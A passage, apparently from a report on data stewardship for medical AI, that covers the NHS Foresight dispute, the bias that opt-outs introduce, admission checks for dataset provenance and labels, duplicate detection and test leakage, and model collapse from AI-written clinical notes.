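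NHS England replied that the project had an agreement, that a GP advisory group had reviewed it, and that only approved researchers had worked on the data, in an environment closed to outsiders. None of this necessarily contradicts Wrigley. According to *NHS* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, the GP group advised on the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and another advisory panel's last review was in November 2022. The training data runs to December 2023, so none of the listed reviews can have examined the model that the team eventually trained.

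Those reviewers examined a programme of COVID-19 research. The programme's own approvals board decided on individual projects and needed its NHS representative's approval, so the NHS did have a say over Foresight. But the doctors whose patients' records were involved had no role at that stage, and they could not have learned about a generative model from a 2021 approval for "COVID-19 research".

The pause had not ended by late 2026. The main source on what has happened since is medConfidential, which complained to the Information Commissioner in July 2025 and is strongly hostile to the project. It says the Commissioner decided that the responsible party was NHS England and not Health Data Research UK, the institute behind the programme, which removed the basis for the complaint against the institute. Outsiders can't readily check this. The regulator's log for September 2025, ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4*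 (2025), records a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, and the regulator withheld part of the information.

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model. According to a passage quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had run a first round of tests on its predictions. They had not yet asked NHS staff to check any results for release. medConfidential adds in its other 2026 post that the team has not submitted the project for approval since the pause.

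The group asks how, in that case, the 2025 publicity could describe the model's benefits. The question is fair, although the researchers could see their results inside the environment and need not have invented anything. Nobody outside could check the claims, and the NHS's web page still credits the model with "significant potential benefits". A steward could avoid this by publicising a model only after its results pass the steward's release checks.

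### Lawful and trusted are different things

The legal question about Foresight is whether training it counted as COVID-19 research. The researchers can argue that it did, because they were testing predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes, and a model can't predict heart attacks after an infection without learning about heart attacks in general. But the model they built could predict almost any health event. NHS England's page lists an aim to "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research", so the team hoped to use the model for more than the purpose that justified the data. Without a published ruling, it is unclear whether the project was lawful.

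A court ruling in the researchers' favour would not settle the question of trust. Kamila Hawthorne, then chair of the Royal College of GPs, said patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have "given permission for" (RCGP, 2025). No patient had given individual permission. The government had ordered GP practices to hand over the data, and the law did not require patients' agreement. A lawyer could reasonably reply that permission was therefore irrelevant, but Hawthorne could reasonably say that this was her concern.

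The government has since opened the same GP data to research beyond COVID-19, but by a different route. Under directions that took effect in February 2026, NHS England can share a patient's GP record with an approved study if the patient has explicitly consented, or if the Mental Capacity Act allows the research on someone who can't decide. Gray names UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England as the first three studies to seek approval. Foresight can't use this route because the 57 million people in its data have not all given explicit consent.

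Even consent has not ended the argument. The health department points out that millions of volunteers agreed to share their records. GP representatives still feared that the promised limits would not hold and that patients would lose trust, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*. They seem to object less to the wording of the new rule than to having seen an old one stretched.

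Any pool could copy a simple rule from the European regulation, which requires access bodies to publish each application soon after it arrives and each permit or refusal within 30 working days. Under that rule, the GPs' committee could have read about Foresight before the training began. If contributors learn about a use of their data from a press release, the steward's approval process has failed, even if lawyers conclude that the use was lawful.

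### What opt-outs do to the data

Distrust has a measurable effect in England, where patients can opt out nationally of the use of their confidential records for research and planning. In 2021 the government announced a plan to collect GP data for those purposes. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing a minister's letter to Parliament, that the plan pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5%, which is probably more than two million additional people. The government suspended the scheme, as it had an earlier one called care.data.

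The same letter describes about 60,000 new opt-outs over four months in 2026, or about 0.1% of England's population. The minister, James Frith, linked them to publicity about Palantir, the American company that supplies software for the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The platform is used to run health services and is unrelated to federated learning. The rise is small compared with the one in 2021. Although these patients were reacting to a supplier rather than a research project, researchers still lose access to their data.

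A national rate also reveals nothing about who left. Suppose that a pool covers one million people, and 10% of them belong to an ethnic minority with good reasons to distrust the authorities. One in five of the minority opts out, against 3% of everyone else:

| | Minority | Everyone else | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before opt-outs | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Opt-out rate | 20% | 3% | 4.7% |
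| Records left | 80,000 | 873,000 | 953,000 |
| Share of the remaining pool | 8.4% | 91.6% | 100% |

The overall opt-out rate is only 4.7%, close to the level England reached in 2021, but the minority's share of the data has fallen from 10% to 80,000 ÷ 953,000, or about 8.4%. The model gets a fifth fewer examples of people it may already serve badly. If a complication affects one in 2,000 of them, the model has 40 cases to learn from instead of 50.

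A steward who knows the original proportions can restore the balance of 10 to 90 by weighting each minority record by 1.25 and every other record by about 1.03 during training. Weighting can't recover the missing cases, and it works properly only if, within each group, the people who left resemble those who stayed.

Reweighting a minority group to make up for opt-outs may not correct the bias they introduce. Suppose that 5% of a minority of 100,000 people have a stigmatised illness, and that 40% of those 5,000 patients opt out because they have more to lose from exposure. If 80,000 of the minority's records remain after all opt-outs, 3,000 of them belong to patients with the illness, a rate of 3.75% instead of 5%. Reweighting the group as a whole does not change this rate. A model trained on the data will underestimate how common the illness is in the minority, and its average accuracy across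 the pool will barely change.

To notice any of this, the steward has to know who is missing. It can't look at the records of people who have opted out, but it can compare the pool with census figures by age, area and ethnicity, and publish the differences. The ethnicity comparison depends on holders having recorded ethnicity properly. medConfidential calls the NHS's pre-pandemic ethnicity data "terrible", and complains that the Foresight preprint doesn't list the better dataset NHS England built during the pandemic. Where ethnicity records are that poor, comparing small areas may be the best a steward can do.

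The European scheme will face the same problem, because each country has to offer its own opt-out mechanism. The Commission does not have to evaluate how opt-outs have affected research and public health until March 2033, four years after the first applications. A steward that trains models in the meantime should measure the effect for itself.

The strongest conclusion from these figures is that trust affects the quality of the data as well as the politics of the pool. Opt-outs are still defensible, because a pool that recruits by individual consent usually loses far more people, as UK Biobank did after sending nine million invitation letters, and the people it loses are no more likely to be a random selection than those who opt out.

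### Why banks have less freedom to pool

Neither opt-outs nor individual consent can work for detecting money laundering, because launderers would opt out or refuse consent. Banks that want to pool customers' payment data therefore depend on what the law allows, which is much less than the European Health Data Space will allow the sepsis company.

The clearest example is Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, the Dutch banks' joint data pool, which looked for patterns that no single bank could see, such as money moving quickly through accounts at several banks. The Dutch government proposed a law that would have given joint monitoring a firmer basis, but in 2022 the country's data protection authority warned that the law would open the way to mass surveillance by banks.

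The European Union then adopted its own rules in Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies directly in every member country from 10 July 2027. Article 75 allows banks to form partnerships and exchange information, including transaction details, but only about higher-risk customers and those about whom a bank needs more information to decide whether they are higher-risk. Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts. Banks may share information generated by an AI system only if humans properly oversaw the process.

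Article 75 doesn't explicitly forbid joint monitoring, but it offers no basis for sharing the payments of customers nobody suspects. The Dutch project searched the payments of large numbers of customers, most of whom were not under suspicion. In 2024 the banks decided to wind down the joint monitoring in its existing form.

Singapore has taken a similar approach with COSMIC, a platform that its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched with six large banks in April 2024. Banks can request or volunteer information about a customer, or post an alert, but only when the customer's behaviour shows enough of the warning signs set out in the rules. The first phase covered the risks of business customers misusing shell companies, abusing trade finance or funding weapons proliferation. The law protects banks from being sued for breach of confidence if they share information in good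 faith and with reasonable care.

These arrangements suit investigators better than people who train models. A model that separates launderers from ordinary customers has to learn from both, but the data banks can exchange is mostly about customers already under suspicion. A model trained on it would tend to reproduce the warning signs the banks started with. Federated training might help, since each bank could train on its ordinary customers' payments without sharing them. But the banks would first have to ask their supervisors whether model updates count as shared customer information.

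Europe will let a company train on the records of every patient who hasn't objected, but it won't let banks pool the payments of ordinary customers. The difference makes more sense given how the data is used. The health regulation forbids users to make decisions that harm individuals based on their records. A bank pool exists to single people out, and a customer flagged by mistake could lose their account.

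## Checking data quality and origin before admission

A hospital can have every permission it needs and still contribute records that would spoil the model. The steward therefore has to check each contribution before any training and decide whether to admit it to the pool. The steward's own staff can check data held in a central copy or a secure environment, but in a federated pool each hospital's staff have to check their own data, following the same written instructions, and report the results.

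### The admission check

1. Identify the source: find out which organisation first recorded the data, and confirm it with that organisation.
2. Confirm the collection context: when, why and how staff collected the data, and from which patients.
3. Test whether the values are plausible.
4. Harmonise codes and units, which means converting them to one common form. Keep the original values too.
5. Compare the people in the data with the people the model will serve.
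6. Audit a sample of the labels against the evidence behind them.
7. Accept, quarantine or refuse the contribution, and write down why.

The checks that take the least effort and are most likely to settle the admission decision come first. A reviewer may learn from one email that nobody knows where a dataset came from, whereas a label audit takes up specialists' time.

If the hospital with 3,000 records joins the sepsis pool and sends records from its own system, identifying the source takes minutes. It takes longer when a member offers data it bought or downloaded, and the labels may have a different origin from the records. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers that report training AI models to make this prediction. According to researchers in Australia, the images seem to come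 from a single collection that contains no blood types. If so, someone added the blood types later, on an unknown basis. The fingerprints may be genuine, so only someone who traced the labels separately would notice the problem.

The context in which data were collected limits the questions they can be used to answer. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 AI studies of kidney disease, found that 60 used the same public set of 400 cases or a direct copy. Every study that used a public benchmark like this could only detect disease that patients already had. To predict who would fall ill later, researchers needed data that followed patients over time.

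In the sepsis pool, the steward should ask when doctors order a lactate test. If they order it only when they already suspect sepsis, the model may learn to recognise their suspicion instead of the illness. Results can also be missing for a reason. For example, a nurse may skip an overnight blood test if it means waking a patient and finding an interpreter, which would leave more results missing for patients who don't speak the local language.

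A dataset's context also includes whether anyone agreed to its collection. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a developer who gathered unverified photographs of children from autism-related websites to train a model to detect autism. By December 2025, more than 90 published papers had used the photographs.

To test plausibility, the steward should check each field over time as well as overall. Suppose the hospital's laboratory switched lactate units halfway through the period, so that the average reading jumped from 3 to 27. The overall average of 15 would look odd, but a monthly chart would show when the switch happened. The steward should also question very tidy data, because real hospital records have gaps. Duplicates and AI-written records need separate tests, and plausibility checks may miss planted false records, because whoever plants them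 will try to make them look real.

Differences in units are easier to harmonise than differences in definitions, because the steward can convert the readings with a fixed factor. In 2016 an international group of specialists redefined sepsis as life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, and dropped older criteria such as fever and a fast pulse. A hospital that labelled its patients in 2014 would have counted some who don't meet the newer definition, and no conversion factor can correct those labels. The steward can apply the new definition to the underlying measurements, if the hospital kept them, or leave out the older records.

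Differences in how datasets were collected can change a medical finding. *Can a blood test predict stroke?*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, reports on a comparison of two national datasets. In the Canadian data, C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation, showed no clear link with later strokes, while studies using UK Biobank found a strong one. The two projects had recruited people of different ages and identified strokes differently. A steward who merged their data under the heading "stroke" would hide those differences from anyone using the pooled data.

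Data that pass every check so far can still come from too narrow a group of people. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that 71% of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 used the same 768 records, from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. It cites evidence that models built on such narrow groups score 0.06 to 0.11 lower on other populations, a drop about as large as the gap between the one-centre and fourteen-centre anal cancer models.

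The comparison also goes out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. The steward should therefore repeat the comparison whenever a new kind of hospital wants to use the model.

### Auditing the labels

The usual training methods assume that correct and objective labels exist. Cabitza (2026) calls this assumption perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. In practice, a label may be one doctor's judgement or a billing code. To audit labels, a specialist who hasn't seen them relabels a sample using the patients' notes.

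Small labelling error rates can do a lot of damage when the illness is uncommon. Suppose 150 of the hospital's 3,000 patients had sepsis, and staff correctly labelled all of them but also gave the sepsis label to 1% of the other 2,850. That adds about 29 false cases. The labels are 99% correct overall, yet about one in six patients labelled as having sepsis (29 of 179) did not have it.

A random sample of 100 records would contain only about six with the sepsis label, and probably at most one of those would be wrong. The steward should therefore sample patients with and without the label separately, for example 50 of each. If one in six sepsis labels is wrong, the auditor would expect to find about eight mistakes among the 50 patients with the label.

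Auditing 100 records per group can catch a bad contribution but can't prove that one is good. If four of the 100 are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Specialists also disagree about borderline patients, so two of them should label some of the same records. If they differ on 10% of those, a 10% disagreement with the hospital's labels is not evidence that the hospital was careless.

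### Accept, quarantine or refuse

The steward can accept data for some uses only. For example, it might allow older records in early experiments but not in the final test. Quarantine means keeping a contribution out of training until the holder answers a specific question, such as which unit the laboratory used. It needs a deadline so that data isn't held indefinitely after people have forgotten the reason. If nobody can identify the source, the steward should refuse the data for any model that might reach patients.

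The 2026 paper *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses its data only to compare methods, because its team could not establish whether the 1,000 records came from real patients. Such a limit protects patients only if later users of the data see it and respect it.

### Two datasets and 125 studies

Without an admission check, datasets can become popular even when their origin is unclear, as has happened on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking there for research data and could not find out where popular medical datasets had come from. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes.

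Researchers checked two datasets against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist of what researchers should report about a medical prediction model. The items cover details such as where, when, why and how the data were collected. Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026).

The values also looked strange, as the Russian medical news report *В популярных медицинских наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности* (Хусаинов, 2026) details. The stroke table has 5,110 rows, with ages that stop abruptly at 82 and only 0.3% of values missing. The pattern of glucose readings changes suddenly after a certain patient number. The diabetes table has exactly 100,000 rows, of which 6,939 are exact repeats. Nearly 30,000 of its patients have a body mass index between 27 and 28, and the whole table has no more than 18 different glucose readings. Gibson and colleagues could not prove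 that anyone invented the data, but they concluded that nobody can verify it.

They then found 125 peer-reviewed studies that used the datasets and contained prediction models. The studies came from teams in 32 countries, and 103 used only the stroke data. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations.

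Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice, though this evidence seems to come mainly from the articles' own statements. A medical device patent cited one model, which doesn't prove that the device contains it, and 86 review articles cited the studies. Another 11 models had become computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online in July 2026. These figures show how far the models spread, but not how many patients they affected.

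Requiring an identified source would have caught both datasets. The stroke data's uploader had warned that the source was confidential and that the data was for teaching, not research. The diabetes data's uploader attributed it to several healthcare providers but refused to name them. A plausibility test would also have raised suspicion, but it could not have shown whether the data was genuine, and a more careful forger could have passed it. A label audit would have been impossible because there were no patient notes to check. The labels were also too vague, since the stroke table doesn't separate strokes caused by a blocked vessel from those caused by bleeding.

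Several research teams gave their own accounts of where the data came from. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and McKinsey's health records among the claimed sources of the same stroke dataset. When Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the data. The paper was later retracted. A member who wants to add a popular public dataset may offer a steward the same defence, but repeated use does not validate data that none of the users checked.

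A Kaggle spokesperson said the site relies on uploaders to describe their data, and that such datasets are not meant as evidence for medical decisions. That is fair for the stroke data, which came with a warning. But Barnett argues that review articles have a "laundering effect" because few readers go back to the original data.

*Scientific Reports* retracted three of the papers because the researchers could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy. By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets, but most of the 125 remained in publication. Nobody yet knows how common the problem is. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that Kaggle datasets made up about 30% of the data sources in 213 studies, and that 16 studies didn't name their data. Stewards can't assume that those datasets are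 sound, though some may be.

### What European rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as many medical devices, as well as listed uses such as emergency triage and credit scoring. The company that provides the finished system must follow these rules, but it relies on the shared data pool to do so, because it can't document why a hospital collected its records unless the hospital wrote down the reason.

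The rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sepsis model sold as a medical device would normally have the later date. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies still have no official standard for meeting Article 10.

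The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A research pool should still complete the paperwork if anyone might later turn the model into a product, because the staff who remember how they collected the data may have left by then.

The European Health Data Space adds a *data quality and utility label*, a standard description that accompanies a dataset. The label is compulsory for datasets collected with public funding and optional for others. The data holder fills it in, and the health data access body can check labels it doubts and revoke them. The Commission must set the label's technical details by March 2027, taking Article 10 into account.

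| Admission step | AI Act, Article 10 | Quality and utility label |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin of the data | Source and supporting documents |
| Context | Original purpose of collecting personal data | Period covered; delay between collection and entry |
| Plausibility | As free of errors and as complete as possible | Completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency |
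| Codes and units | Cleaning and other preparation | Formats, standards and a data dictionary |
| Population | Representative of the people and setting where the system will be used | Population covered and how representative it is |
| Labels | How staff labelled the data; possible biases | Review, audit and examination of bias |

Neither instrument tells a steward how many labels to audit or what error rate to accept.

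STANDING Together, an international project that published its recommendations in December 2024, asks for more detail about who is in the data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations, some for people who document health datasets and others for people who use them. The project asks for a plain-language summary, an account of how staff recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and a statement of which groups are missing. The recommendations are voluntary, but a steward can make them a condition of joining.

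Good documentation can be short. *Data from: Detecting diabetic retinopathy through machine learning* (Daskivich, Gandhi and Ogunyemi, 2026) contains records from a public healthcare system in a large American city. Its description gives the number of patients (40,631), the dates of their visits and the measurements included. The team supplied the data before and after filling in missing values, so users can tell which values came from patients and which were calculated.

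### Does compulsion lower quality?

A hospital that joins a voluntary pool usually wants the resulting model, so it has much more reason to correct its records than a hospital that must supply data to strangers. The European scheme fines hospitals for late delivery but does not reward them for correcting a wrong diagnosis code, so they will probably send their data on time and in whatever state it is in.

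Legally requiring organizations to share data may not be enough to obtain it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results on a public website. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only about 41% of the trials they checked had met the deadline, at a time when the authorities had not fined anyone.

But volunteers don't necessarily curate their data either. People uploaded the stroke and diabetes tables voluntarily, and Kaggle rewards popular datasets with rankings and badges, whatever their quality. The glioblastoma consortium had committed members and a shared purpose, but Site 48 still outlined its tumours wrongly.

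Quality may depend on who checks the data and what the holder gets in return. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, which works largely with routine records rather than volunteers' data, employs full-time staff to validate new data before uploading it, according to Dominy. In England, the NHS paid GP practices for several years from 2006 to record new patients' ethnicity, and the records became much more complete.

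Hospitals join the Stroke Registry of Northwestern Germany voluntarily but must take part if they want certification as a stroke unit, according to *Development and Validation of Prediction Models for Severe Complications*. The registry had 155 hospitals when the researchers collected their data, which suggests that certification is a strong incentive to join. The paper doesn't compare the quality of the registry's data with that of a mandated registry. Such direct comparisons are scarce, so arguments for or against mandatory participation rest mostly on reasoning about incentives and a few examples.

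A mandate to contribute data seems worth the loss in quality when the steward can check the data and quarantine what fails. The steward can correct many errors in a small rural hospital's records, but only if it receives them, and the hospital might not join a voluntary pool. Without those checks, a mandate could produce a larger collection of bad records.

Under the European scheme, users' fees can cover a holder's costs of preparing data, which removes one reason for doing it badly. But access bodies don't have to audit every dataset, so the sepsis company might discover a problem only after waiting a year for the records. It can reduce that risk by first asking for anonymous statistics, which the regulation allows as a separate and simpler request. For example, a table of sepsis cases by hospital and month could reveal a sudden change in the definition of sepsis before the company applied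 for any records.

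## Detecting duplicates, leaked test data and AI-written records

The combined pool can be faulty even if every hospital's records pass the admission checks. Suppose the smallest of the three sepsis hospitals transfers a patient to the largest. Each hospital gives her its own patient number and contributes an accurate record, so the pool counts her as two patients. If one record goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the result is *test leakage*, which inflates the model's score. This can happen by accident, and AI-written notes that look like a doctor's own can also enter the pool unintentionally.

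### How the same case gets in twice

Measures that protect privacy are one cause of duplicate records. In *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 95,129 brain scans from 21 datasets. They explain that a study may give participants new codes when it publishes a new version of its data, so a merger of the old and new versions includes the same people twice. Some people also join several studies, and one was screened at seven or more sites within a year. Research groups then copy each other's collections, including the duplicates.

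Drug companies can test the same compound independently. Because each keeps its structures secret, neither finds out.

Duplicates have long been a problem in public image collections. In 2020, teams trying to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays merged public collections, some of which already contained images from the others. A team could therefore unknowingly test its model on images from its own training data. Brain-tumour researchers have since had the same problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited the three public MRI collections that this field uses most. The largest merges three other collections and contains 83% of a collection that some papers treat as a separate dataset. In the largest collection, 28.8% of the test images have a near-identical copy in the training data.

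### What leakage does to the score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and the steward tests it on 1,000 cases, 100 of which were also in the training data. If the model gets all 100 right, and 80% of the other 900, it scores 100 + 720 = 820, and the steward reports 82%. A model with a true accuracy of 81% that had seen none of the test cases would rank below it.

The inflation is at most the duplicated share multiplied by the model's true error rate, here 10% × 20% = 2 points. It may be smaller, because a model won't always get a duplicated case right. A lot of leakage can therefore go unnoticed when a model is very accurate. If its true accuracy is 98%, its score can rise by only about 0.6 points even with 28.8% of the test images duplicated.

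Near-copies of test images in the training data inflated scores in some studies but not in others. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, trained the same model on two sets of equal size and similar make-up, one of which included near-copies of test images. The near-copies raised accuracy from 96.5% to 99.1% and the share of meningiomas detected by 7.5 points. Meningioma was the class that the model trained without near-copies missed most often. *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, a study of ear images, also found that models scored higher on duplicated test images. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a mouth-screening tool, found no such inflation, although 17% of its test images had near-copies in the training data.

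Removing duplicates from the test set changed the average score by less than one point, a smaller effect than Vangala and colleagues expected. The small change doesn't make the scores reliable, because the remaining test images weren't clean either. The team matched many of the images to an older release that listed patients. Of the test images it could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also appeared in the training data. A program given only details such as the file's size and dimensions, and nothing of the brain, could tell tumour from no tumour with 96% accuracy, because the images with and without tumours had come from different sources.

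Keeping each patient's data in only the training set or the test set is therefore necessary but may not be enough. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes a pathology slide dataset in which no patient appears in both sets, yet every test patient comes from an institution that also supplied training data. The glioblastoma project avoided this overlap by keeping whole sites out of training.

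Test data can also leak when no records are copied. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that detected autism with a reported accuracy of 99.9%. Two of its three data sources were questionnaires in which the "autism" label meant a total above a fixed number, so the model only had to add up the answers. Data from the test site had also been used to choose the final version of the model and to correct for differences between scanners. With every leak closed, the brain-scan model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A steward can prevent much of this by holding the test data and releasing only final scores.

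### Searching for copies

The simplest search uses a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short code. Identical content always gives the same code, and any change gives a completely different one. When Li and colleagues changed a single point in each of 100 scans, every code changed. They computed the codes from the image alone, so copies still matched when only the file's compression or descriptive details differed. But hashing misses a copy whose image has changed at all, for example by resizing.

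To find near-copies, researchers trained a model to turn each scan into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for scans of the same person. The software proposed 9,802 pairs, and one researcher reviewed them in four and a half hours and accepted 5,123. Together they linked 6.4% of the patient codes in the collection to at least one other code. Of the groups of linked codes, 82% spanned more than one dataset, so a steward who checked each dataset separately would have missed most of them. The search also found all 54 duplicate pairs that genetic data had confirmed.

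The number of duplicates a search finds depends heavily on the method and the reviewer. When a team at the University of Pennsylvania ran the same software on its own scans, a deliberately stricter reviewer accepted only 303 of 3,323 pairs. A standard image-matching method that Vangala and colleagues tried flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray collection that had no duplicates. Other searches find too few matches. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* describes a brain-tumour collection whose publisher called it free of duplicates. A first search matched 757 of its 1,600 test images to training images, and a second, which also looked for mirrored and rotated copies, matched 1,269. Huang and colleagues tested their search on images whose patients were known, and it caught only 5.8% of the pairs from the same person.

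A steward should test any duplicate search on data whose duplicates are already known, including a collection with none, before trusting it on the pool. Asking data holders to keep a patient code with every image is also much easier than guessing later which images came from the same patient.

### When nobody can see both copies

Federated training makes duplicates much harder to find. The small hospital can see its record of the transferred patient and the large hospital can see its own, but nobody can compare the two. The Pennsylvania team audited its scans without sending any images out, but it could only find duplicates within its own collection. To find a person scanned at two institutions, they would have to compare their sets of 512 numbers, which are designed to recognise individuals.

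The ten drug companies in MELLODDY avoided the search altogether. They didn't need to know which compounds they shared, only to make sure that a shared compound never ended up in one company's training data and another's test data. Simm, Humbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, describe a rule that each company runs on its own computers:

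1. Convert every compound to a standard form with the same software, so that, for example, different salts of one drug count as the same compound.
2. Reduce the compound to its *scaffold*, the core of rings that is left after removing the side chains, trimmed to three rings where possible.
3. Write the scaffold as a line of text and put it through a hash function. The companies can add a shared secret to the text so that outsiders can't reproduce the result.
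4. Use the resulting code to pick one of five groups. Three groups are for training, one is for choosing between versions of the model and one is for the final test.

Suppose two companies each have compounds built on the same core. Both calculate that these compounds belong to group 4, so both reserve them for the same purpose, and neither learns that the other has compounds with that core.

The companies hashed each compound's scaffold because chemists make compounds in families, and a model trained on one member can often predict results for the others. Hashing the whole compound would have kept only identical compounds together. A random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test data. Simm and colleagues compared splitting methods on data from four of the companies and on a public dataset, and splits that kept families together always gave lower scores than random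 splits. The lower scores are more useful because chemists want predictions for families that aren't in the training data.

The scaffold rule can put two very similar compounds in different groups if their scaffolds differ slightly, and it puts every compound without rings in the same group. It also splits small experiments unevenly. Among those with roughly 100 to 1,000 compounds, 46% had a group with fewer than five compounds, compared with 18% under random splitting. The main alternative, encrypted clustering, compares compounds across companies without revealing them, but it needs far more computing and programming. When the four companies tried ordinary clustering on their own data, it kept similar compounds together only about as well as the scaffold rule.

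Hospitals could adapt this method if they share a national patient number. Each would hash the number with a shared secret, so the transferred patient would fall on the same side of the training/test split at both hospitals. She could still count twice in training, but that matters less than having her records in both the training and test data. The method fails for patients whose number is missing or mistyped, and it can't link patients across countries that use different numbers.

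### AI-written notes in the record

Many doctors now use *ambient scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. By 2025, 62% of the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic's records software had adopted one, according to Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted*. A hospital can adopt a scribe and still write most of its notes without it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that AI-written notes made up 8.6% of the notes in one network of emergency departments up to June 2025. But use can grow fast. In *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, the share of consultations that used the scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in 16 months.

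If a pool trains a model on these notes, and that model drafts the next notes, errors can build up. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety *model collapse*. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed test of this in medicine, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, using more than 800,000 synthetic data points. They trained a model on real data and had it produce synthetic data. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic data alone, had that one produce more, and repeated the process for four generations. The models' tasks were writing clinical text, writing reports on real chest X-rays, and generating X-ray images.

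In the written radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample that the team examined, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The models given real X-rays did no better, and the share of their reports that were unique fell from 96% to less than 1%. The share of reports with "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a dangerous condition rose from 13% to 40%. In the generated images, the share of male patients rose from 53% to about 70%.

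The models also became wrongly confident. The team measured *perplexity*, which falls toward a minimum of 1 as a model gets better at predicting a text. In one experiment, the fourth-generation model scored 1.08 on its own reports, so a test on text like its training data would have made it look nearly perfect. On real reports it scored 211.5, about 39 times worse than the model trained on real data.

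The paper's figures for collapsed lung conflict and are best ignored. In one analysis, detection of the condition falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the final model reports it in 95% of all images, yet also calls 95% of the images normal. But other findings disappear and variety declines across several datasets and models.

The team then tried three remedies. For text, the results after four generations were:

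| Remedy | Training data in the fourth generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 |
| Mixing in real data | 5,000 reports, of which 25%, 50% or 75% real | 8.2, 6.8 or 6.2 |
| More synthetic data | 25,000 synthetic reports | 346.6 |
| Filtering | 25% real reports, plus the synthetic ones most like real ones | 8.1 |

Mixing in real data worked, but adding more synthetic data made results worse. Filtering barely changed the perplexity, but it roughly doubled the surviving vocabulary, and for images it made 25% real data almost as good as 50%. He et al. found 75% real data the most reliable overall. Results varied so much from report to report that the benefit of including some real data is much better established than the differences between 25%, 50% and 75%.

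### How closely this resembles a hospital

The main experiments are a worst case because each generation lost every real record, whereas a hospital keeps its old notes and adds new ones. The Spanish service uses the scribe for 31% of consultations, so it is closer to the mixture with 75% real data, where the damage was much smaller. However, that mixture drew fresh real reports in every generation, and a pool would have fewer of those each year if almost all new notes began as AI drafts.

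The text models were also weak. One of the main ones was GPT-2, from 2019. Two physicians changed 57% of the text when they corrected discharge summaries from a model trained on genuine ones, so the output was poor even before any collapse. The model that wrote the radiology reports received no patient information and just produced plausible text. A scribe works from a real conversation, which probably helps, but the X-ray models worked from real images and still collapsed.

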